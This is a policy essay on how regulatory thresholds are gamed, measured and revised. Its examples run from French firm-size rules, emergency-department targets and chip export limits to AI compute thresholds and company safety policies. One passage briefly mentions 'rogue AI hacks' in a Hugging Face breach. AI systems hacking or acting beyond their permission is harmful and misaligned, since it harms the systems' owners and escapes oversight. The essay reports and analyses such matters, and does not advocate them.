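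There is a reasonable case for reviewing these models individually. Only a few companies release them, the models differ from one another, and a definition may be out of date within months. Individual review also lets officials consider everything they learn about a model, including evidence that a compute threshold or a single test would miss. They would look closely at a model like Astra whatever its developer called it.

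A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before it learns what officials will accept. A published threshold would let it plan safeguards in advance. Case-by-case review can also follow published criteria. The judges in *Gillick* left each decision to a doctor but published the conditions the doctor had to consider.

In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Anthropic had to withdraw two models, while OpenAI only had to limit a release. Without published criteria or reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous or officials simply treated the two companies differently.

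## How people and firms act when they are near a line

A published cutoff lets a company prepare for its duties or work out how to avoid them. The table illustrates four ways people and firms can respond when they are close to a line, using a French rule that gives firms extra duties once they have 50 employees and an English target for patients to leave an emergency department within four hours.

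| Response | A firm near 50 employees | A hospital near the four-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change the thing itself | Stops hiring at 49 | Treats patients sooner |
| Change the measurement | Declares 49 employees when it has 52 | Records a false departure time |
| Relabel | Splits into two companies of 30 | Sends a waiting patient to a ward and calls it an admission |
| Move to something the rule does not count | Buys machines or pays for overtime | Keeps patients outside, where the clock has not started |

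A real change in behavior can help or harm the rule's purpose. The English government wanted hospitals to treat patients sooner, but French legislators did not want firms to stop growing.

### The fiftieth employee

Suppose a firm has 49 employees, and each extra one would add €5,000 a year to its profit. At 50 employees, new legal duties would cost it €32,000 a year. Hiring one more person would therefore leave the firm €27,000 worse off. Growing to *n* employees pays only if

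5,000 × (*n* − 49) > 32,000

which means at least seven new employees, for a total of 56. A firm with enough work for 50 to 55 people will stay at 49, while a firm with enough work for 56 or more will grow past the line.

The result changes if the firm pays the €32,000 only once. An extra employee who stays useful for ten years brings in €50,000, so hiring even one person is worthwhile. But if the firm expects the extra work to last only two years, one employee would bring in €10,000, so the firm waits.

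### How researchers measure bunching

When many firms make this choice, an excess of them ends up just on the favourable side of the line, which economists call bunching. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how many firms would have been there without the rule:

1. They count the firms at each size.
2. They set aside a window around the cutoff, where the rule may have changed firms' behaviour.
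3. They fit a smooth curve to the sizes outside the window.
4. They extend the curve across the window.
5. They subtract the curve from the actual counts.

In this invented example, the curve falls by ten firms for each extra employee.

| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Actual firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 530 | 530 | 0 |
| 48 | 520 | 560 | +40 |
| 49 | 510 | 800 | +290 |
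| 50 | 500 | 310 | −190 |
| 51 | 490 | 400 | −90 |
| 52 | 480 | 440 | −40 |
| 53 | 470 | 460 | −10 |
| 54 | 460 | 460 | 0 |

There are 330 extra firms below the line and 330 missing above it, as we would expect if firms had only moved from one side to the other. Researchers can carry out steps 3 to 5 with a single equation. If *c* is the number of firms of size *w*, they fit

*c* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*w* + *β*₂*w*² + … + *β*ₚ*w*ᵖ + *γ* + error

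The *β* terms describe the smooth curve. *γ* is zero outside the window. For each size inside the window, *γ* equals the gap between the actual count and the curve.

The method assumes that the curve would have been smooth without the rule and that the rule has no effect outside the window. It also relies only on recorded values, so it can't distinguish a firm that stopped hiring from one that misreported its size.

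### French firms at 50 employees

A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (a body of elected staff representatives), form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The data cover about 2.2 million firms a year, but the main results concern roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

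In many countries the number of firms falls with size according to a power law, which means that each doubling of size divides the number of firms by about the same factor. Garicano and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 1.8, which implies about 3.5 times as many firms with 50 employees as with 100. The French data depart from this pattern near the line, with a bulge that peaks at 49, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer firms than expected at larger sizes. About 12% of firms with 49 employees reported the same size two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

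Garicano and colleagues inferred from this pattern that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They estimated that the economy lost 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

These figures depend heavily on the model. Gourio and Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, also started from the excess of firms at 49 employees, but found it consistent with a one-off cost of about one average annual salary, followed by a payroll tax of only 0.04%. For a firm that has just grown to 100 employees, that adds up to about 1.4 salaries over ten years, compared with about 13.6 under the estimates by Garicano and colleagues.

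Both models assume that firms reporting 49 employees really have 49. *Do French companies under-report their workforce…?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) checked this against payroll records, which employers must file for each worker and which are much harder to falsify. When firm size was recalculated from these records using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared.

The share of firms declaring fewer employees than payroll records showed rose from about 50% to 70% at the 50-employee line. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that careless counting would not produce.

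The legal duties depended on full-time equivalents over a period of months, counting two half-time workers as one, and not on the number in the tax return. But unions and employees could not calculate that figure, while the declared number was often public. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passed 49. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, a working paper by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), found no similar jump with its own, more accurate measure of size. It adds that a false number in this part of the tax return carried no real penalty.

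Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to explain their results, because France employed 2,190 inspectors and employees are hard to hide. They also found that firms just below the line invested more per worker and that their employees worked about 3.6% more hours a year, which suggests that the firms were avoiding new hires. But misreporting can produce the same pattern. If a firm with 52 workers declares 49, and researchers divide its investment by the declared number, its investment per worker appears 6% higher than it is.

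The payroll evidence is more convincing about the spike itself. The duties still had some cost, since firms would otherwise have had no reason to misreport. But the payroll evidence does not completely settle the larger economic estimate. Garicano and colleagues obtained similar results from payroll data, because their estimate depends mostly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50. Askenazy and colleagues see no clear drop in those data. The dispute had practical consequences, because supporters of a 2019 French law that softened the thresholds had cited the high cost estimates.

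### Four hours in an English emergency department

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer at least 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target lowered to 95% in late 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the weekly target could be fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Managers could also lose their jobs.

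Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a very large spike in departures just before the four-hour deadline. To estimate when patients would have left without the deadline, they counted departures in ten-minute intervals and fitted a curve to visits shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400. They chose the 400-minute cutoff so that the number of extra patients before the deadline matched the number missing after it.

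The target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes for patients inside the window, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after the deadline to before it. It also raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%, without significantly increasing hospital procedures or length of stay. This suggests that doctors admitted many of the extra patients just to meet the deadline, an example of relabelling. The extra admissions raised the cost of care over 30 days by about 5%.

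Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. A year after the visit, the reduction had shrunk to about 3%. Assuming the benefit lasted only one year, each extra year of life cost about $43,000, slightly above the range that Britain normally considers good value.

A lower death rate before the deadline could be misleading if doctors had hurried the healthiest patients through. Gruber and colleagues tested for this using characteristics that treatment cannot change. The patients moved forward were no different in age or in how often they had arrived by ambulance, but they were slightly more likely to be women and had slightly worse medical histories. Worse health would tend to raise the death rate, so selection probably does not explain why it was lower.

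Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out whether shorter waits or extra admissions saved lives. The target cut waiting times most for patients with serious conditions, and their mortality also fell most. When wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but mortality fell by about the same amount. Both results suggest that shorter waits saved lives.

Few hospitals seem to have met the target by falsifying waiting times. Accurately recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and the departures from this pattern suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of visits. That test would miss careful falsification. But 23% of hospitals missed the annual target by less than two percentage points, and they could have avoided penalties by changing a few more records.

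The study estimates what would happen if hospitals no longer had the deadline but kept their staff and computer systems. It can't measure the effect of the whole policy, which had also led hospitals to reorganise their departments.

### Babies at 1,500 grams

Bunching can also appear when nobody is trying to get onto one side of a line. Doctors classify babies weighing less than 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and many hospitals give these babies more intensive care. In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2010) compared American babies just below and just above the cutoff. They used regression discontinuity, the method other researchers applied to the drinking age. Babies just below the cutoff were less likely to die, although lighter babies usually have a higher risk. The extra care appeared to save lives for about $550,000 each.

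Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010) objected in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs* that the babies on each side of the cutoff were not comparable, because hospitals often round birth weights to the nearest 100 grams or the nearest ounce. Hospitals with less precise scales tend to have poorer patients, whose babies are less healthy on average. Recorded weights of exactly 1,500 grams and 53 ounces (1,503 grams) both fall just above the cutoff, so the group just above it included extra babies who were already at higher risk.

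To test this, Barreca and colleagues repeated the comparison at every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000, using four measures of mortality. When they compared only babies very close to each round number, all 84 estimates showed lower mortality just below it. Special care can't explain this pattern, because most of those weights don't change a baby's classification. When they left out babies with rounded weights, the apparent benefit of weighing just under 1,500 grams fell almost to zero.

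The published version of their objection, *Saving Babies?* (2011), was milder. It concluded that the original estimates were highly sensitive to whether babies very close to the line were included, which weakened confidence in the estimates. Almond and his co-authors replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* that the estimates shrank without those babies but remained large. In low-quality hospitals, excluding them made little difference.

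The $550,000 figure is therefore unreliable, but extra care may still help. *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson, 2013) used the same kind of cutoff in Chile and Norway. Children who received the extra care had lower mortality and later scored higher on school tests.

### What a spike can mean

The spikes at 49 employees, four hours and 1,500 grams look similar on a graph but have different causes. Many French firms were evading the law, English hospitals were mostly doing what the government wanted, and American hospitals were rounding numbers. A regulator that treated every spike as cheating would have punished English hospitals for treating patients faster.

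Researchers needed evidence that the rule did not use to tell these cases apart. Payroll records showed the misreporting, death records showed that the waiting-time target had helped patients, and comparisons at other round numbers showed the problem with birth weights. A spike caused by real changes is beneficial only if the quality that the rule is meant to target improves along with the proxy. It did in the emergency departments because waiting itself was dangerous.

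### Chips made to fit the export limits

Companies have designed chips to avoid American export limits. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips for training AI. The main limits were on how much arithmetic a chip could do and how fast it could exchange data with other chips, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached or exceeded both.

The first limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992, just over the limit. It could exchange 600 gigabytes of data per second, exactly the other limit.

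Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800. Nvidia had changed the products themselves and complied with the rule as written. But the H800 was very useful for training, and DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3.

In October 2023 the department removed the data-exchange limit, so slowing a chip's data exchange no longer exempted it. It also added a limit on performance relative to a chip's area, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The new rule covered the A800 and H800.

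Nvidia responded with the H20. For a chip of that size, the lowest relevant limit was a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. Nvidia made it much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but faster at reading its memory. The rule did not count memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant licences. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell China some chips more powerful than the H20, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing them by default. Only chips below new limits on both arithmetic score and memory speed qualified for that review.

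Changing the formula can't block every way around the controls. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the controls themselves provide no way to check whether chips reach a restricted buyer through a third country. They also can't prevent a buyer from combining many slower chips or renting computing power from a cloud company.

### Staying below a training-compute line

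AI developers could respond to compute thresholds in similar ways, but the evidence that they have done so is much weaker. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Possible route | How it could keep a model below the line | Which legal rules respond |
|---|---|---|
| Distil a larger model | A large "teacher" model produces training material for a smaller "student" | The EU counts the compute used to produce that material |
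| Modify an existing model | A company starts from a trained model and counts only what it adds | The EU's one-third rule covers large changes, and Illinois adds later changes to the original total |
| Divide the training | Several companies or computing centres each do part of the work | The laws count compute for the whole model, wherever the training takes place |
| Use more compute after training | The model makes many attempts or reasons for longer | None of the compute counts includes it |

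Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company might train a teacher model above the EU threshold, never offer it in the EU, and sell only a student model distilled from it there. Suppose the teacher has 200 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Generating 2 trillion tokens of training material with it takes about 8 × 10²³ operations, and training a 30-billion-parameter student on them takes another 3.6 × 10²³. The total is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth of the EU threshold. Counting the synthetic material therefore more than triples the student's total but leaves it well below the threshold, unless the Commission also counts the teacher's own training.

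**Modification.** The one-third rule allows a series of smaller changes. Three unrelated companies could each add 30% of the original model's compute in turn. The final model would have used almost twice as much compute as the original, although no company had added more than a third. Ansari's other paper, on compute used after training, cites two related methods: reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a small trained model into a larger one instead of starting again.

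Developers might avoid a threshold by dividing what it measures. President Biden's revoked order had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters in a single data centre, which a developer might have avoided by spreading its machines across several sites. Spreading out the machines would not avoid a threshold based on a model's total compute. Dividing the work between separate models is harder to regulate. Harned cites an experiment in which researchers combined six openly available models, and the combination beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on a test of responses to instructions. It is unclear whether a law should add up the compute of six models trained by different developers.

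Rules for counting training compute do not capture compute used after training, because the developer has no extra training to report. The EU can still designate models by capability. This power also covers a capable model distilled from a larger one, and a combination of small models if the Commission treats the combination as a single model.

All four methods are technically possible, and developers already use most of them to save money or improve performance. But neither Harned nor Ansari documents a developer using them to avoid a legal threshold. A model's low training compute is not evidence that its developer was avoiding one. For example, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the American line, but it has recommended a lower line that would cover more of them.

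A developer could also change the measurement without changing the model. Under the EU's guidelines, an estimate should be within 30% of the true figure. A developer whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could report 0.84 × 10²⁵ and stay within that margin. The two methods of estimating Llama's compute gave results that differed by 16%, so a developer near the line might get under it without lying by choosing the method that gives the lower figure.

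Researchers can't yet check for this by looking for bunching. They would need reliable compute figures for many models on both sides of the line, and errors in outsiders' estimates would blur any spike just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

### Which measurements are easiest to alter

The table ranks five measurements from hardest to easiest for the regulated party to alter. The order is a judgment based on who takes each measurement and whether someone else can check it.

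| Rank | Measurement | How someone could alter it | What makes that difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age, from a birth certificate | A young person could forge or borrow a document | The state recorded the date years before the person had a reason to change it |
| 2 | Weeks of gestation | A parent could give a false date, or a doctor could favour one reading of an uncertain scan | An early scan usually fixes the date months before the birth |
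| 3 | Brain death tests | A doctor could skip a step or misread a response | Another doctor can repeat the examination, and a laboratory measures carbon dioxide |
| 4 | Training compute | A developer could leave out some training or choose a low estimate | Chip, electricity and payment records exist, but few outsiders can see them |
| 5 | AI capability tests | A developer could choose easy tests, make little effort to reveal an ability, or interpret the results narrowly | Outside testers can repeat some tests if the developer gives them access |

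Compute is easier to verify than capability test results because an inspector can reconstruct a training run from records, while no comparable record shows how well a model would have done if testers had tried harder. A developer may also produce a low test score without meaning to, and even an honest developer may struggle to prove that it tried hard enough.

A quantity's place in this ranking can change depending on who records it. French firms could easily understate their headcount on a tax form but not on the payroll. Age would fall to the bottom of the table if a website simply asked users for their date of birth.

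## How lines are moved

A firm that does not want to stay below a line can try to get the line moved. How hard that is depends mostly on who can change the number.

| Route | Who acts | Usual speed | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Legislators | Years | Britain's bill to lower the voting age to 16 | Lock-in: an outdated number survives because no majority agrees on a new one |
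| Court ruling | Judges | Whenever a suitable case arrives | *Roper v. Simmons*, which raised the minimum age for the death penalty from 16 to 18 | Sudden change that nobody could plan for |
| Delegated power | A government agency | Months, if it chooses to act | The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute line | Capture: the regulated firms lobby the agency harder than anyone else does |
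| Reference to a professional standard | A medical or technical society | Overnight | Nevada's death statute, which follows the neurologists' guideline | Legal change without a vote by elected lawmakers |
| Automatic indexing | Officials applying a formula | Every year | The size at which US companies must report a merger | The index may track the wrong thing |
| Expiry date | Nobody, unless legislators renew the rule | On a fixed day | The US ban on gun magazines holding more than ten rounds, which lapsed in 2004 | The line disappears by default |
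| Revision by the party it binds | The company itself | Days | AI developers' safety policies | The company loosens the line when it starts to hurt |

These speeds are only typical. American states ratified the amendment setting the voting age at 18 in about 100 days in 1971, because almost everyone agreed on it. The commissioners who tried to revise the statute on death gave up after more than two years.

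A line can also drift when its number stays the same but its effect changes. In 1972 the US Treasury began requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Fifty years later the threshold had not changed, although prices had risen about sevenfold, so banks were reporting many transactions that would have been too small to report at 1972 prices. Congress avoided this in merger reporting by tying the main threshold, which it set at $50 million in 2000, to the size of the economy. By 2025 the threshold had risen to $126.4 million. Indexing works for mergers because the government already publishes a good measure of what causes the drift.

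People cannot plan around a cutoff that keeps changing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI lawmakers, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait.

### The blood pressure line of 2017

Doctors record blood pressure as two numbers, the systolic pressure when the heart beats and the diastolic pressure between beats. Until November 2017, American doctors generally diagnosed high blood pressure, or hypertension, when the systolic pressure was at least 140 or the diastolic at least 90. The American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other organisations then published a guideline that lowered the line to 130/80.

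Paul Muntner and colleagues estimated the effect using a national health survey. The share of American adults classified as having hypertension rose from 31.9% to 45.6%, or from about 72 million people to 103 million, although no one's blood pressure had changed.

About 4.2 million more people were advised to take drugs, far fewer than were newly diagnosed, because the guideline recommended drugs for people just above the new line only if they already had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. The rest of the newly diagnosed were given advice on diet, exercise and weight.

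The committee relied heavily on SPRINT, an American trial published in 2015. It enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over who had a systolic pressure of at least 130 and an increased risk of heart disease, but not diabetes. Doctors aimed for a pressure below 120 in half of them and below 140 in the rest. After about three years, 5.2% of the lower-target group had suffered a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a related event, compared with 6.8% of the higher-target group. In the lower-target group, 3.3% had died of any cause, compared with 4.5% in the other. The lower target also caused more fainting, dangerously low blood pressure and kidney injury.

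SPRINT is good evidence for treating high-risk patients more intensively. It is weaker evidence for the new diagnostic line, because it compared two treatment targets, and about nine in ten participants were already taking blood pressure drugs. A healthy 35-year-old with a reading of 132/78 would not have qualified for the trial. The researchers also measured blood pressure with an automatic device after patients had sat quietly for several minutes, which often gives a lower reading than a hurried measurement. A clinic that applies the new cutoff to hurried measurements will diagnose some people who would fall below it if measured the way the trial did.

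The American Academy of Family Physicians refused to endorse the guideline because it thought the committee had given one trial, SPRINT, too much weight and had not properly reviewed the harms of treatment. It was also concerned that the committee's chair had led SPRINT's steering committee. A researcher who has spent years on a trial may find it hard to judge how much it proves, though this is a different problem from capture by industry.

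European cardiologists kept their line at 140/90 in 2018 and again in 2024, when they added a category of "elevated" blood pressure below it. A person with a reading of 135/85 therefore has hypertension under American guidelines but not under European ones.

Newer trials have strengthened the case for lower targets. In a Chinese trial of 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes, published in 2024, aiming for a systolic pressure below 120 instead of 140 reduced major cardiovascular events by about a fifth. The American guideline of August 2025 kept the line at 130/80 but recommended drugs even for low-risk patients who are still above it after three to six months of lifestyle changes. Many of the people who received only a diagnosis and some advice in 2017 have therefore become candidates for medication.

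Britain's limit on treating premature babies moved in the same way, through a professional body's guidance rather than a vote in Parliament. Medical societies can respond to new trials much faster than legislatures. But patients and doctors may reasonably disagree with them, and a doctor can decline to follow a guideline more easily than a company can ignore a statute.

### How fast a fixed compute line drifts

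Training compute drifts in the opposite direction from the cash-reporting rule, because a fixed line misses more and more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that once took *C* operations takes

*C* / *r*ᵗ

after *t* years. With a threefold annual fall, what took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, after two years.

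Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of this rate in 2024. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

| Compute needed halves every | Fall per year | What took 10²⁶ takes, after two years | Time until it takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
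| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |

Their data end in 2023, and progress has probably been faster since then. Later Epoch AI estimates based on test scores are higher, and Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models also suggests faster progress. The rate for a particular dangerous ability, such as hacking, could also differ from the rate for predicting text.

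Legislators who want to correct the drift have to decide what to keep constant. The next table starts from a line of 10²⁶ and assumes that methods improve threefold a year while the largest training run grows fourfold. The last column shows how much compute the original methods would have needed to match a training run at the line.

| What stays constant | The line after two years | Equivalent compute with the original methods |
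|---|---|---|
| The number in the law | 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| The ability of a model at the line | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| The line's share of the largest training run | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

Someone worried about a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, should want the line to fall, while someone worried that a regulator will have too many models to examine should want it to rise. After only two years, the two lines differ by a factor of 144, so people who agree that the current number is outdated can disagree about which way to move it.

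### Pressure to raise the European line

In Europe, most of the pressure has been to raise the line. France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

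The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new statute, through a delegated act. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object.

That instruction leaves open whether the line should be raised or lowered. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, an older model can fall behind without becoming less capable, which is a reason to raise the line.

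The Commission has moved slowly. In July 2025 it planned to brief the member states at a meeting that September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. This is awkward because a higher threshold would leave more models for the Commission to designate individually, and it would need good criteria to do so.

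The latest available report, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), said in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to cross 10²⁵ within months, but that the Commission still had not committed to an update. The line remains at 10²⁵. Delegation has given Europe the power to act quickly, but so far the line has changed no faster than it would have under a legislature. Delegation has also left companies planning their next training runs without knowing whether the number will still apply.

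### Pressure to lower the American line

President Biden's executive order introduced the American threshold of 10²⁶ in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds no strong technical basis for it. Three states and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, have copied the order's number. Each copy makes the number harder to change, because a state that changes it alone creates a different rule for the same companies. New York's law originally also covered distilled models, which would have included some capable models trained with little compute. The state's legislature dropped that provision in March 2026 in favour of California's wording.

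Anthropic's proposal to use 10²⁵ for large developers would break with this pattern. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a 10²⁵ threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation on AI safety. Sacks argued that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, so a line a hundred times lower would reach developers of much less capable systems. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) also reports his concern that well-funded companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

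Sacks is right that a compute line of 10²⁵ operations on its own would reach fairly small companies. At the chip prices used earlier for a run of 10²⁶, a run of that size costs about $14 million. If complying costs $2 million a year, that is 10% of a company's revenue at $20 million and 0.4% at $500 million. But a revenue test like California's removes most of this problem, and Anthropic's proposal is also limited to large developers.

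His comparison with today's leading models is less persuasive, because a model a hundred times smaller than the largest one may still be dangerous. The drift calculation gives a better comparison. If methods improved threefold a year, a run of 10²⁵ operations in December 2026 achieves what would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ in October 2023, when Biden signed the executive order. The proposed line would therefore still be looser than the original one was then. At the slowest rate in the table, it would be somewhat stricter, equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁵ in 2023.

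Anthropic wants some lines to be harder to cross than others. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft's thresholds for deaths and damage mirror California's. Critics considered the draft weaker than the main AI safety bill already before Congress. A low line for coverage can be consistent with a high one for blocking, since examining a harmless model does much less harm than banning it, but the objection is that a developer helped to write both.

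### California's review of its own definition

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Early drafts of its successor, SB 53, gave a similar power to the attorney general. In the final version, the Department of Technology only recommends updates each year, and the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them.

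California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that this change was one of several made to address opponents' concerns. It has a democratic advantage, because elected legislators keep control over which companies the law covers, but it is a slow way to correct a number that can lose most of its meaning in two years. In his veto message, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom had asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The law he signed has a fixed number, and the analysis is provided separately as advice.

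The same amendments moved the incident threshold by limiting some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. Less than a year later, the breach of Hugging Face apparently fell outside the law, largely because it had injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier one. The narrower wording made the breach much easier to exclude, though the broader wording might not have covered it either.

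The department must advise whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still reflect current technology, research and international standards. Its first formal review is due by 1 January 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists annual deadlines through 2030 and shows no report filed so far.

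The state's Government Operations Agency had already published a separate report for the governor in November 2026, written with advice from four outside experts. According to the governor's summary of its main proposals, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and release, and make companies report more kinds of incident. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of the main proposals sets a new compute threshold.

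If the legislature adopts these proposals, the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ will matter less, because some duties will apply on both sides of the line. But officials will have to set other cutoffs, deciding how much human input keeps a project from counting as self-improvement and how serious a danger justifies a shutdown.

### Lines that follow the frontier

A definition can also refer to the most advanced models of the day instead of a number. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop such a definition with industry. The definition would be based on dangerous capabilities and updated regularly. The aim is to keep the strictest rules for a small group of models. The number of models above 10²⁶ is expected to grow, so without some adjustment, rules meant for exceptional cases would apply routinely.

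A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

Ranking companies is practical because the office would always have five to watch, however fast the industry grew. But a company's legal duties would depend on its rivals. A developer in sixth place could become subject to the caps because a company above it slowed down. Developers also keep their research secret, so none could be sure of its rank in advance. The rule might encourage companies to slow down to drop out of the top five, an unusual case where avoiding a line could serve the line's purpose.

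Relative lines make sense when the main worry is that a new model will have abilities nobody has seen before. Regulators should then watch the most advanced models, because surprises are most likely there. A relative line is a mistake when the worry is a particular harm, such as help with making a known pathogen, because it stops covering models that are still dangerous.

Lawmakers can guard against this by fixing the point of comparison. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly available from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has a similar effect.

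A law could also combine the two approaches by covering every model that passes a fixed test of dangerous ability as well as the few largest models of the year. The test would keep older or smaller models covered after others had overtaken them, and the size rule would keep regulators informed about the frontier. Such a law would depend on better capability tests than developers have now.

### Companies that revise their own thresholds

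Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies can revise these policies faster than any government can revise a law, and there are good reasons to let them. They wrote the first versions before anyone knew how to test for the AI abilities the policies cover, and a threshold that seemed reasonable when it was written may turn out to be impossible to measure.

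OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It reduced four risk levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, preferring to handle it through rules on product use. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI had also dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had not listed this among the changes.

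Anthropic changed its security requirements in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The new wording no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Anthropic grouped these insiders with the most capable government hackers, as attackers that ASL-3 was not meant to stop. The distinction is defensible, since few companies could stop a skilled and trusted employee, but the change made the requirement easier to meet shortly before Anthropic had to meet it.

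A much larger revision followed in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest measures are in the second group. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could be less safe. The company also added regular public reports on the risks of its models. In May it reworded its higher line for biological weapons.

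Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of version 3.0, told Time magazine he worried that moving away from all-or-nothing thresholds could let danger build up gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm. A bright line is supposed to prevent this kind of build-up, in which each new model may be only slightly riskier than the last.

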